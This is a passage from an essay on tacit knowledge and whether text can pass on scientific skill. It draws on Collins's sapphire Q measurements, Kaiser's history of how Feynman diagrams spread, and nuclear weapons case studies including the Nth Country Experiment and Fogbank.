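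| Thread | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk for most runs | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognized |
| Grease | Apiezon, a commercial laboratory grease | Lard or grease from the skin | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognized |

He found no transfer of the fifth kind, uncognized knowledge, because both groups already shared the same broad scientific language.

The leader of the Glasgow group, whom Collins calls Donald, thought patience was the most important lesson. In many measurements, several matching readings are a good sign, but here they could simply mean that the same amount of energy was leaking out each time. Collins compares the skill to golf, which stays difficult after a first success, rather than to riding a bicycle.

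Shorter pumping made this patience practical. Checkhov accepted a vacuum ten or a hundred times worse and could do about twice as many runs. This choice makes physical sense, since Bourhill and colleagues found that below a certain pressure the remaining gas was no longer the main source of loss. A published paper would probably give the pressure of the final run and leave out the exploratory ones, so a reader who copied that pressure would waste hours on every trial.

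The short suspension also saved time. A thread has its own resonances, and if one falls near the crystal's frequency, the thread drains energy from the crystal. If waves travel along a thread of length l at speed v, its resonances are v/(2l) apart. Bourhill and colleagues fitted a speed of 2,200 metres a second to their niobium wire, so a 30 cm wire has a resonance every 3.7 kilohertz. A 3 cm wire has one only every 37 kilohertz, which makes it much less likely to match the crystal's frequency.

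Braginsky and two colleagues had published a drawing of a crystal on a very short suspension in their 1985 book, *Systems with Small Dissipation*, but Collins points out that readers could easily take it for a schematic. The laser builders' circuit diagram, by contrast, really was schematic about the length of the lead. A newcomer could not tell from either drawing whether the length mattered.

The clamp had to grip the thread sharply at the point of entry without cutting it. That instruction can be written down, but Collins argues that there is no exact language for how much care to take. The clamping also depended on the choice of thread. Fine tungsten wire might double the Q, but the experimenters had to polish it to a degree they could not describe and clamp it very precisely. Silk tolerated less precise clamping, perhaps because it compresses, so Checkhov kept tungsten for final measurements.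 He gave the Glasgow group the right silk as well as his knowledge, since other kinds had given lower readings in Moscow.

The 1985 book also mentioned grease. It recommended a fatty film where the thread touches the crystal, and gave pork fat as an example. The Glasgow group had used Apiezon instead, and changed to lard after watching Checkhov. He showed them two methods:

- He rubbed lard into a thick Italian thread, wiped off most of it and hung the crystal from the thread, which left a thin ring of grease. He then hung the crystal again from the fine Chinese thread, so that the thread lay in the ring.
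- Or he drew the fine thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

Some members of the Glasgow group turned out to have better skin for greasing the thread than others, and the group's notebooks began to record whose grease was used. The crystal wobbled if there was too much grease, and the thread stuck and slipped if there was too little. After one disappointing run, a physicist whom Collins calls Ericson judged from the look of the ring that there had not been quite enough grease, but he could not say how much would have been right.

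### Trust

Before the visits, Western physicists had reasons both to believe and to doubt the Moscow readings. The result broke no accepted law, and errors were likely to make readings too low. Braginsky was well known among physicists working on gravitational-wave detectors, and Kip Thorne, a theorist at Caltech, had supported him in the West for two decades. But one scientist said the experiments involved a lot of "black magic". Western physicists also did not know how to rank Russian universities, and one of the Moscow group's early results in another field had led to a public disagreement with the American experimentalist Robert Dicke.

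A few days in Moscow convinced the Glasgow group that the readings were genuine, although they did not see a high one there. They remained confident through the failures that followed, and even after Checkhov's mistake about the sample. Collins observes that a similar sequence of events would almost count as disproof of a paranormal claim. Because the Glasgow physicists kept going, he concludes that trust can lead to a successful replication as well as result from one. Another physicist similarly told him that helium-neon lasers take so much patience to line up that nobody would persist without knowing they can work.

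Donald said he trusted Checkhov partly because of Checkhov's character and partly because of what happened at the apparatus. Checkhov would suggest a small change and the reading would improve, or he would warn that another change would make it worse, and it would. The second reason is stronger evidence because the group could check his predictions at once. He could have made some of them by email if the Glasgow group had described their set-up well enough, but a week together let the group see many of them come true and see how carefully he worked.

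Trust of this sort could also keep people working on an effect that does not exist. The risk was smaller here because a high Q is hard to produce by accident, so once the Glasgow group had measured one, they no longer had to rely on Checkhov's word. Researchers had no such check on the disputed gravitational-wave detectors of the early 1970s.

### Could a text have done the same?

Collins mentions that an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire. If it was fully independent, the visits were a quick way to acquire the skill but not the only way. He also mentions an American group that seems to have measured high Qs in glass by an entirely different method. This may be the Syracuse University group of Penn, Harry and colleagues. *High quality factor measured in fused silica* (2000) describes how they hung a silica rod from a chain of bobs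 to isolate it from its support. They measured a Q of 57 million, about twice the previous best at room temperature.

The later work in Perth gives a better idea of what the 1985 book could teach. Locke and colleagues took from it both a formula for the energy lost to the wire and the advice about the surface of the crystal. The formula predicts that Q will rise and fall regularly as the wire gets longer, and they found the best length to be 37 mm. These are their readings with niobium wire:

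| Wire length | Clean crystal | Greased crystal |
|---|---|---|
| 35.5 mm | 10 million | 55 million |
| 36.5 mm | 20 million | 90 million |
| 37.5 mm | 100 million | 150 million |
| 38.0 mm | 29 million | 95 million |

Changing the wire's length by half a millimetre could change the reading more than threefold, and grease improved the reading at every length. A reader who knew that both mattered could search for good values without a teacher, because each reading would show whether the last change had helped. The exact amount of grease may be impossible to describe, but an experimenter can find it by adding a little more and measuring again. Ericson needed fewer runs because he could judge the ring of grease by eye.

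There are two reasons to be cautious about this. Physicists in Perth may have learned things in conversation that their paper does not record. The formula is also only a rough guide. Bourhill and colleagues, at the same university, had to add a term to it to fit their own data. They also had to make a new suspension for every length they tried, so the condition of the surface and the position of the loop could change between readings. Some of the apparent effect of length may come from these changes.

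Collins's own article is further evidence that people can write much of this down. In a few pages it covers the silk, both ways of greasing it, and, in a sentence each, the pumping time and the short suspension. But Collins could write those sentences only after the visits had shown both groups which details were worth mentioning, so the difficulty with these details was in choosing what to say.

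### Four routes to routine

Collins lists four ways a difficult skill becomes routine: personal contact reveals overlooked details, better science lets people write down habits they hadn't known were important, the skill spreads through a whole community while remaining tacit, or "turnkey" equipment removes the need for it.

The Glasgow group learned the method through personal contact. By 2003, greasing the wires was routine enough to mention only briefly. In *Report to the April 25, 2003 Core Optics Downselect Committee Meeting*, Willems and Busby (2003) state that they polished their wires and greased them with lard. They tested two 40 kg sapphires at Caltech, both meant as prototype mirrors, and each had a Q of at least 200 million in one of its vibrational modes. The type of steel wire made no systematic difference. Willems and Busby may have learned the method from print, from colleagues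 or from both, so their success does not show how the skill reached California.

Martelli, Piergiovanni and Vetrano (2009), in *A gentle nodal suspension for measurements of the acoustic attenuation in materials*, introduced a ready-to-use support that touches only one surface of the sample and applies no force to it. The experimenter can also tell whether the support or the material is limiting the reading, which the Glasgow group could not do in 1998. Experimenters now balance a disc on a curved lens, at a point where the disc hardly moves for many of its vibrations, so they need no thread, clamp or grease.

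In *Mechanical Characterisation of Silicon for the ETpathfinder Test Masses*, Iandolo, Amato and colleagues (2025) used this support to test silicon for a prototype detector in Maastricht. They needed about three suspensions per sample. The readings agreed to within 10%, and they kept the lowest loss for each vibration. They had to cut thin discs from the large crystal to fit the apparatus, and some vibrations gave unreliable readings because the centre of the disc moved. But they could identify those vibrations with a computer model and explain the problem in print.

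Sapphire did not become the standard mirror material. It expands considerably when it warms, which causes another kind of loss at room temperature. According to *Technology for the next gravitational wave detectors* (2016), this ruled it out for room-temperature detectors, though KAGRA in Japan uses cooled sapphire mirrors.

### Reporting how hard a result was to get

Collins thinks patience is the one lesson in the table that papers could easily convey. He proposes that experimenters report how hard it was to get a result the first time and how hard it still is, which he calls a second-order measure of skill. He had developed the idea with Trevor Pinch and Larry Carbone in work on veterinary surgery. His sample wording describes a group that needed 17 months and about 165 day-long runs for its first success, and now needs about 7 two-hour runs for a new sample, with a range of 1 to 13.

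A reader could use these numbers to decide when to give up. If every run by a newcomer had an independent 1 in 165 chance of success, someone who stopped after 20 runs, the number of suspensions Glasgow tried in three weeks, would have had only about an 11% chance of succeeding. Their failure would be weak evidence against the original claim. Real runs are not independent, because people learn from them, but the reader would at least know whether to expect days or months of work. By contrast, a laboratory that used the lens support of Iandolo and colleagues and still had scattered readings after 20 suspensions would have good reason to suspect a fault.

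The measure does not show what to change between runs, so the Glasgow group could have learned from it to be patient, but not to use silk or lard. Reporting it takes only a few sentences, however, and a worker who hands on an unfinished problem in writing could include it just as easily. Collins thought that authors leave such details out because, under the conventions of scientific writing, admitting the difficulty would look like weakness.

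## Learning Feynman diagrams from papers and from people

Building a laser and hanging a sapphire both take manual work, but theoretical physicists work mostly with pencil and paper and publish much of what they write. If papers fail to pass on skill only because they leave out things like the feel of a greased thread, theorists should be able to learn each other's methods from journals. Collins conjectured that his argument covered theory too. David Kaiser's *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005) gives the fullest evidence on the question. Kaiser traced how physicists learned to use Feynman diagrams, a method of calculation that Richard Feynman introduced in 1948, and found that nearly all the early users had learned from other users. The main exception was a small group in the Soviet Union.

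### From a drawing to a calculation

Feynman designed the diagrams for quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how electrons interact with light. Electrons can emit and absorb virtual photons, which are very short-lived particles of light. To find the probability of an event, a physicist assigns a number called an amplitude to each way it could happen, adds up the amplitudes, and squares the size of the total. Physicists use the diagrams to keep track of the ways an event could happen.

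Kaiser, in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, uses the example of an electron that an electromagnetic field deflects. In the simplest case the electron meets the field once and nothing else happens. In the next simplest, it emits a virtual photon at point 1, meets the field at point 0, and reabsorbs the photon at point 2:

```
            ~ ~ ~ ~ ~ ~
          ~             ~
  -------1-------0-------2-------
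                 ~
                 ~
               field
```

Each piece of the drawing stands for a factor in the amplitude:

| Piece of the diagram | Factor |
|---|---|
| Each of the three corners, where electron and photon lines meet | eD |
| Electron line from 1 to 0 | B(1,0) |
| Electron line from 0 to 2 | B(0,2) |
| Photon line from 1 to 2 | C(1,2) |

Here e is the charge of the electron and D keeps track of its spin. B and C are the amplitudes for an electron and a photon to travel undisturbed between two points. The physicist multiplies the factors and integrates over all the places and times where the three points could lie:

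A = e³ ∫ D B(1,0) D B(0,2) D C(1,2)

The simplest diagram has one corner and contributes eD. The second has two more factors of e, and because e² is about 1/137 in suitable units, it should matter roughly a hundred times less. The next level has seven diagrams with five corners each, which should matter about a hundred times less again. A physicist can therefore stop after a few levels and still have a good approximation.

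A page of rules is enough to teach this translation. The user must also find every distinct diagram without counting any twice, and then work out integrals that may run to many lines of algebra. Many of these integrals are infinite, and renormalization, the procedure for removing the infinities, works only if the user groups the right terms together. The user must also judge which problems the method suits.

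Feynman first presented the diagrams to 28 theorists at a private meeting in Pennsylvania, after a day-long lecture by Julian Schwinger on a rival method. Nobody seemed able to follow him, and some asked in exasperation what rules governed the drawings. Meeting the inventor was not enough to learn the method. Freeman Dyson, a younger physicist who had talked at length with both Feynman and Schwinger, then wrote two articles that gave step-by-step rules and derived them from the underlying theory. They appeared in 1949, months before Feynman's own articles.

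Users had trouble with Feynman diagrams even after the rules were in print. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two young researchers exchanged increasingly detailed letters to work out why they kept getting different answers to what should have been the same calculation. In 1953, a senior theorist at Stanford still thought it worth mentioning in a letter of recommendation that a student understood the diagrams.

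### Dyson's colleagues at Princeton

In autumn 1948, Dyson joined 11 other junior theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Most were postdocs, researchers on temporary appointments after their doctorates. Their new building was not ready, so they spent much of the term crowded into one office, where Dyson taught the others to use the diagrams and organized joint calculations. They then took teaching jobs around the country and trained their own students.

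Kaiser went through the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, page by page for 1949 to 1954 to find out who used the diagrams. Citations would have misled him, because some authors cited Feynman or Dyson without using the diagrams and others used them without citing either. He then reconstructed the authors' contacts from letters, unpublished lecture notes, acknowledgments and interviews.

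He found 114 authors. The Princeton postdocs and people they had trained or worked with in their new jobs submitted more than four-fifths of the articles. Dyson or one of his pupils had taught the great majority of the authors, and all but two of the rest had dealt directly with Feynman. Departments without such contacts did not use the diagrams, even years after the instructions appeared in print. Fritz Rohrlich, who had learned from Dyson, advised a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change his dissertation topic or leave graduate school, because nobody from the Princeton network worked nearby.

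The high share of authors with a personal link is not decisive evidence that the diagrams had to be learned in person. More than 80% of these authors were graduate students or postdocs when they began, and people at that stage learn almost everything with help from a supervisor or colleague. A similar survey of a much easier technique might also find that most users had learned it from someone they knew. The departments that never took up the diagrams are better evidence, because they had the same journals. But Kaiser's account does not show how many of their members tried to learn from the articles and failed, and Rohrlich's student was advised not to try. Counting published authors also misses anyone who learned the method privately and never published with it.

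Good teaching did not ensure correct results either. With Dyson's help, two of the Princeton postdocs, Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, used the diagrams to calculate the electron's magnetic moment as 1.001147, in units where the simplest theory gives 1. It took eight years for other physicists to find a series of errors in the routine algebra, which anyone could have checked from the written rules. Correcting the errors changed the moment only in the fifth decimal place. But physicists already knew the first correction to the moment, and Karplus and Kroll's value for the second, which they had set out to find, was several times too large.

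### The United States, Japan and the Soviet Union

Kaiser, Kenji Ito and Karl Hall extended the history to Japan and the Soviet Union in *Spreading the Tools of Theory* (2004). The three countries differed in how easily physicists could get the papers and in whether they could meet people who used the method.

| | United States | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to papers | Easy | Severe shortages after the war, but a physicists' newsletter from 1948 | Foreign journals often came very late |
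| Access to users | Princeton postdocs in many departments | Some visits to Princeton from 1948, then colleagues at home | No informal contact with Americans until 1955 |
| Uptake | Rapid from 1949 | Fastest, from 1949 | Slow from 1952, much faster after 1955 |

Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, put numbers on the comparison. Kaiser was one of the team. They treated the diagrams like an infection that passes from users to potential users. In their simplest model, new users appear at a yearly rate of

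β × S × I / N

where I is the number of users, S the number of potential users and N the whole community. If almost everyone is still a potential user, β is the number of people each user wins over in a year. The best fits gave about 0.5 for the United States, 2.0 for Japan and 1.3 for the Soviet Union.

The Soviet figure is surprisingly high for the country where the method started most slowly. The fit begins in 1952 with about two users and hardly any potential ones, so even a high rate per person produced few new users at first. It also covers the years to 1959, by which time visits had resumed. Japan comes first in all three of the team's models, but the figures vary a good deal between models.

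These fits can't show that contact was necessary, because in every model a physicist starts to take up the method only through contact with someone else. The historical record is more useful. Bettencourt and colleagues report that practically every user in all three countries had first dealt repeatedly with other users. They know of only one case in which a few physicists learned the method well enough from articles or textbooks alone.

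Prior knowledge probably helped Japan's physicists adopt the diagrams quickly. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga had developed a theory during and after the war that Dyson proved equivalent to Feynman's, so Japanese readers of Dyson's articles already had much of the physics. They also met each other often, though they had few meetings with Americans. Theorists formed a national group in 1948, which circulated its own newsletter and preprints, and from 1949 the university system expanded tenfold, which moved young physicists to new departments. All this happened within about two years, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of similar tools from the effect of good organization.

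The Harvard case gives reason to doubt that knowing similar tools was enough for physicists to take up Feynman diagrams. Schwinger had independently developed an approach very like Tomonaga's, and his students had easy access to both the papers and advice. They learned something about the diagrams but made little use of them in their dissertations and early articles. Schwinger later remarked disparagingly that the diagrams had "brought computation to the masses". People who already have a working method may find a new one easier to understand but have less reason to adopt it.

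### Learning from journals in Moscow

Boris Ioffe seems to have belonged to the Soviet group in Kaiser's account. In January 1950 he started work at a Moscow nuclear laboratory now called the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics. His memoir, *Landau's Theoretical Minimum, Landau's Seminar, ITEP in the Beginning of the 1950's*, describes how he read the new papers by Feynman, Schwinger and Dyson when he was supposed to be calculating electric fields for an accelerator. He translated some of them into Russian. Nobody in Moscow was proficient in the methods then, and only a few people were learning them. American journals often arrived late, and some came stamped "classified".

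Kaiser accepts that physicists in this group learned from texts with no discernible contact with other users. He argues that they learned to calculate adequately in one way but did not gain a sense of how else they might use the diagrams. People who learned in person improvised more. He considers this a difference of degree, so text conveyed part of the skill.

Ioffe's recollections suggest that the group got further than this. He worked with Alexei Galanin and Isaak Pomeranchuk on an infinite set of linked equations for mesons, particles that physicists then thought carried the nuclear force. He and Galanin also noticed that certain large terms recurred at every level of the electrodynamics calculation. Lev Landau, the most influential theorist in Moscow, proposed adding them up. Landau and two co-authors concluded that an electron's effective charge falls at high energy. Galanin and Ioffe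 repeated the first step and found the opposite. Landau's paper was ready for publication by then, but it had a sign error, which he corrected. The corrected work appeared in 1954, before foreign physicists began to visit.

This is one man's recollection, written about fifty years later and partly about his own successes. He does not say how long the learning took or how many others gave up. But someone with a merely adequate grasp of the method would be unlikely to catch an error in a new calculation by Landau.

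Soviet physicists also applied the methods in other fields. According to Mukhin's *Richard Feynman and Julian Schwinger and condensed matter physics* (2018), applying quantum field theory to systems of very many particles was difficult, and physicists around Landau made the main contribution. However, the study covers the late 1940s to the early 1960s, so some of this work came after contact with the West had resumed.

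The Moscow readers had never met a Western user of the diagrams, but they studied together. Four members of Ioffe's laboratory learned the methods as a group in 1950. They could compare answers every day, and Landau came for discussions every Wednesday. Their experience shows that one community could learn the method from another through text, but not that a single reader would have learned it from journals alone.

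### Motivation and permission to learn

Many Soviet physicists avoided the diagrams for the simpler reason that Landau disliked them. He did not believe that renormalization could deal with the infinities. The first two speakers who tried to present Feynman's papers at his seminar were thrown off the podium after 20 or 30 minutes. A third succeeded in 1951 or 1952. Landau told one graduate student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions, and called Ioffe a snob for preferring refined theory to real physical problems.

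Pomeranchuk, Ioffe's supervisor, started a separate seminar in October 1951, and Ioffe reported on Dyson's work at its first meeting. The laboratory's theorists also had to design a reactor to produce tritium for the weapons programme. Pomeranchuk allowed them to do pure science from eight in the evening until midnight.

Slow uptake in Moscow is poor evidence that the papers were hard to learn from, because many potential readers had a strong reason not to open them. The faster uptake after 1955 is ambiguous too. Soviet and American physicists began to meet at length that year under the "Atoms for Peace" programme, but new textbooks were also appearing, the number of physics students was growing quickly, and Landau himself had by then worked on the subject.

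Influence of this kind mattered in Princeton as well. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute, was sceptical at first and delayed Dyson's efforts to win people over for several weeks, until Hans Bethe intervened. The postdocs who learned from Dyson had a teacher, a group that thought the diagrams worth learning, and a set of problems to try them on. Kaiser counts all of this as personal contact in his figures.

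### Local versions and textbooks

Physicists who learned the diagrams in person learned to use them differently depending on where they trained. Kroll's students at Columbia kept to Dyson's rules, while students at Rochester gave the rules less weight and Geoffrey Chew's group at Berkeley dismissed them almost entirely. Students drew diagrams in styles similar to their advisers', and Kaiser writes that with practice one can use a physicist's diagrams, and the calculations they were drawn for, to predict where that physicist trained.

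Most users also applied the diagrams outside the area for which Feynman and Dyson had worked out the rules. Fewer than 20% of the diagram articles in the *Physical Review* between 1949 and 1954 dealt with the fine corrections in electrodynamics that the method handled best, while more than half dealt with nuclear topics. For nuclear forces, the quantity that corresponds to e² is between 7 and 57. Each further level of diagrams should therefore matter more than the last, so it makes no sense to stop after a few. In 1951 Feynman warned Enrico Fermi not to believe any calculation in meson theory that used one of his diagrams. Theorists kept using them anyway, often to picture collisions or classify new particles.

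These uses came from local teaching, and a reader in another city could not have found them in Dyson's articles. But they don't all seem to be skills that the articles failed to convey, since some were inventions Dyson did not have and others were applications Feynman thought were mistaken. Dyson's written rules may have been a better guide than a Rochester adviser for someone trying to reproduce the method faithfully.

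By the mid-1950s, textbooks made the rules easy to look up. A 1955 textbook by Josef Jauch and Rohrlich had a table matching each piece of a diagram with its mathematical factor. Bettencourt and colleagues think that in later years people could, in principle, have learned the method more easily from books and lecture notes. Most students still had a teacher, and Kaiser found that in the early period such texts reinforced personal training but rarely replaced it.

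Computer programs now draw and evaluate Feynman diagrams. When Kaiser wrote, an ordinary desktop machine could handle a thousand simple ones in about five minutes. A program can follow only explicit instructions, so people must have been able to write down the whole procedure for these calculations, even though they were hard to learn in 1950, but they have not written a comparable procedure for deciding which problems are worth diagramming.

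Kaiser uses the term carefully, writing of "something like tacit knowledge". He acknowledges the historian Kathryn Olesko's observation that scientists had explicitly codified much of what others later called tacit, such as how to analyse data. He keeps the idea because it draws attention to how much physicists learned outside texts, but he does not claim that texts could never have taught it.

### Readers who share the writer's training

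Ioffe was unusually well prepared to learn from Dyson's articles. To become Landau's student, he had spent almost two years passing examinations in mathematics and eight courses in theoretical physics. The reading for quantum mechanics included papers by Bethe, in German, of about 100 pages each. Ioffe had about an hour for each exam problem, and Landau came in every 15 or 20 minutes to look over his shoulder. In 1949 he had also used the laborious older technique to calculate how polarized light produces pairs of particles, so he already knew the kind of problem the diagrams were meant to simplify when he read about them.

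Ioffe had never met Dyson, but they knew much of the same physics, so Dyson's articles didn't have to teach it. Part of Ioffe's training had been in person, under Landau and Pomeranchuk, though none of it was about diagrams. This fits Hertzberg's screwdriver example, in which a manual works for someone who already has the basic skills.

Shared training did not always help. Ted Welton had studied with Feynman when they were undergraduates and was an expert in quantum electrodynamics, yet he repeatedly needed Feynman to coach him in the diagrams, as did Bethe, Feynman's senior colleague at Cornell. Ioffe had a written set of rules with a derivation, which the audience in Pennsylvania lacked. Dyson had produced it by talking to both inventors and then working out what a reader would need. For an expert reader, the quality of the text may have mattered more than closeness to the inventor.

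In 1950 Bethe wrote to an American consul that his group needed an Italian physicist at Cornell because it could not get enough information about his theory to use it. Bethe was trying to get the physicist a visa, so he had a reason to stress the need for a visit. A complaint by Fermi in 1947 is harder to discount. Fermi could not reproduce a calculation in one of Bethe's papers until the two met that summer, although both were experts in the field and had worked closely together during the war. Kaiser does not report what was missing. It may have been a step that Bethe thought too obvious to print. Fermi could then have asked about it by letter, but only if he knew which step to ask about.

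## Nuclear weapons work and the limits of written records

Fermi could ask Bethe about a missing step when they met, but once the last people to practise a technique have retired or died, their successors have only the records and whatever equipment survives. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that this could happen to nuclear weapons. MacKenzie reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

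MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that designing a nuclear weapon takes judgment as well as explicit knowledge. Designers acquire that judgment by working beside experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with test explosions. The usual view is that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the physics is in the textbooks, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that widely copied explicit knowledge would survive anything short of a social catastrophe. But if all design work and testing stopped for perhaps two generations, nobody would be left to pass the judgment on. People could make the weapons again, but only by reinventing them, because the surviving papers and hardware would not be enough to copy from. Similarly, modern archaeologists believe they have recovered the skill of making Stone Age flint tools, but they cannot be sure their methods are the original ones.

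### What the designers said

Much of the evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. The interviews covered only unclassified matters, so they dealt with how people worked rather than with particular weapons. The designers described their computer models as approximations. They relied on experience to decide which results to trust, and on test explosions to correct the models.

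One nuclear weapons designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". This is a single attempt, and "too dynamic" could mean that the knowledge changed faster than anyone could write it down, rather than that nobody could put it into words.

The interviewees estimated that a newcomer with a suitable background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Their estimates of the number of experienced designers in the United States in the late 1980s were about 50 and about 70. Younger designers took their results to senior colleagues for review. According to an account of production quoted in the article, the documents had never been exact enough to guarantee a faithful copy, and plant workers learned to make up for the imprecision.

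Designers had a reason to stress judgment, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests and wanted to show that computers could not replace testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi considered this motive and found that neither the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban nor the computing specialists, who might have wanted to defend their models, denied the role of judgment. But most interviewees had worked only on highly refined weapons with little margin for error, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that simpler ones may require less judgment.

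### What later programmes gained from documents and from people

If documents were enough, a country with the necessary materials and a good description of a weapon should have been able to copy it easily. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the national programmes to test this. Their dates are approximate.

| Programme | Start | First test | Help with weapon design from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
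| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed description from a spy, but no experienced designers |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at the American laboratory, and a manual they wrote from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known attempt to copy |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Little, although Soviet experts trained thousands of its nuclear engineers |

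Even the American physicists had badly underestimated the work. In 1942 Oppenheimer, who would direct the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. This shows that knowing the physics was not enough, but the other knowledge they needed was not necessarily tacit, since the physicists may have lacked explicit knowledge that engineers already had. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this possibility, though they think the historical record is against it.

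The Soviet Union came closest to copying from text alone. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the first American bomb. When Yuli Khariton, the head of the Soviet design team, requested 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later wrote that the documents had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. But his team would have had to check the stolen papers however complete they were, because it could not be sure they were accurate, and Khariton had an obvious reason to credit his own scientists.

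Britain had a manual and more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. The scientists had to leave their records behind, but they hoped their manual would spare Britain most of the work the Americans had done. They could list the parts of the weapon and explain its principle, but they knew much less about how to make the parts, because between them they had taken part in only some of the laboratory's work. An early plan for atomic research had assumed fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme employed over 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on weapons.

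The dates in the table are a poor measure of what any country learned from documents. Every country listed also had to produce its own nuclear material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi say they cannot tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which seems to count against the view that contact with experienced people matters most. But Stalin gave his programme enormous priority, while the British programme had fewer resources and struggled to get skilled staff released from other government work.

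Livermore, a second American laboratory, did not have to produce its own material. It opened in September 1952, and its cleared staff could read what Los Alamos had written, but few of them had designed a weapon and the two laboratories were on bad terms. Its first two tests failed, the first so badly that the tower holding the device was left standing, and it had no successful test until March 1955. These failures are weaker evidence that documents were not enough than they appear, because Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos. The first tests of the overseas programmes all seem to have succeeded, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against their argument.

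Later programmes also benefited from knowing that a bomb was possible, a fact that can be conveyed in one sentence. The Soviet government turned a modest research effort into an all-out programme only in 1945, after the Americans had used the bomb. Later teams also knew which approaches had worked and could save effort by pursuing only one. Like the reports Collins proposed on how hard a result was to get, this information helps people decide whether to persist but does not teach them what to do.

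Iraq's programme, which began in the mid-1970s, could buy much that earlier programmes had to develop. Inspectors who examined it after the 1991 Gulf War found that the Iraqis had searched the literature thoroughly and bought a great deal of equipment, but had not made a weapon. The article attributes much of this to a shortage of skilled people. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had also set the programme back, so the failure again had more than one cause.

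### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s Livermore tested how far newcomers could get in designing a nuclear weapon from published literature. The test was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would acquire nuclear weapons next, and the National Security Archive (2025) has collected the available records. In spring 1964 the laboratory asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience, to produce a credible design without using classified information. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

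The physicists could use open publications and the laboratory's unclassified computing support. They had to communicate with the monitoring committee in writing, because the organizers worried that a raised eyebrow or a look of surprise might reveal something. The organizers expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years, and the design had a "hypothetical test" in April 1967.

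Nobody built the device. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, told the two men after their last briefing that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", as Dobson recalled decades later. A State Department notice called the design workable.

Outsiders cannot check this judgment, because the government removed the main conclusions and most of the details before releasing the reports. The Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubt that the experiment succeeded, and that the original report included a critique by reviewers F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, which is also heavily redacted. The blog post *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) adds that designing a bomb on paper is a small task compared with producing the material, making the parts and assembling them.

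Even if the design was sound, Frank thought that not just any three physicists could have produced it, and he placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also knew that a bomb was possible and had two decades of publications that the wartime scientists had lacked. Dobson and Selden believed that their design was credible without a test, but they learned only at the end whether experienced designers agreed, and a country working alone would have had no such experts to ask.

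The experiment is still good evidence against a strong version of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, that newcomers cannot get far with a design unless practitioners teach them. It does not show whether people can learn from text how to make what they have designed. Frank himself did not conclude that documents were enough. In his introduction to the briefings, he recalled the post-war belief that a few pieces of paper could carry the secret of the bomb to another country, and said that most technical people would consider understanding much harder to pass on than that.

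### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s and then stopped, but in 2000 needed more to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, later investigated what went wrong and reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the warheads, had few records of how to make Fogbank. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

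NNSA recognized the risk at the start and planned three precautions. It would open a new plant early enough to allow two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, and work in the pilot plant stopped for a time when NNSA moved the money elsewhere. NNSA put off work on the substitute until 2007, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. NNSA had warned in a review of an earlier refurbishment that this assumption is often wrong.

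In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort did not solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby.

GAO blamed management for the delay and noted that the plant opened a year late, almost exactly as long as the whole programme was delayed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cited GAO's findings to rebut journalists who used Fogbank to cast doubt on the whole effort to maintain old warheads. Even if better management had given the staff more time, they would still have had to find the fault.

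*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, explained the fault. The old process had left an impurity in the material that the final product's quality depended on. Nobody had realized this, so nobody had specified or controlled the amount. The modern process removed more of the impurity, which made the product worse. Once the new team understood the cause, they could add the impurity deliberately and monitor it. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* later drew attention to the article.

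This was unrecognized knowledge in Collins's sense. The original staff could not have warned their successors about the impurity because they had never noticed that it mattered. With a perfect copy of the old instructions, the new staff would still have purified the material better than their predecessors and produced the same bad batches. Keeping the old plant running would have preserved the result only until somebody improved the purification.

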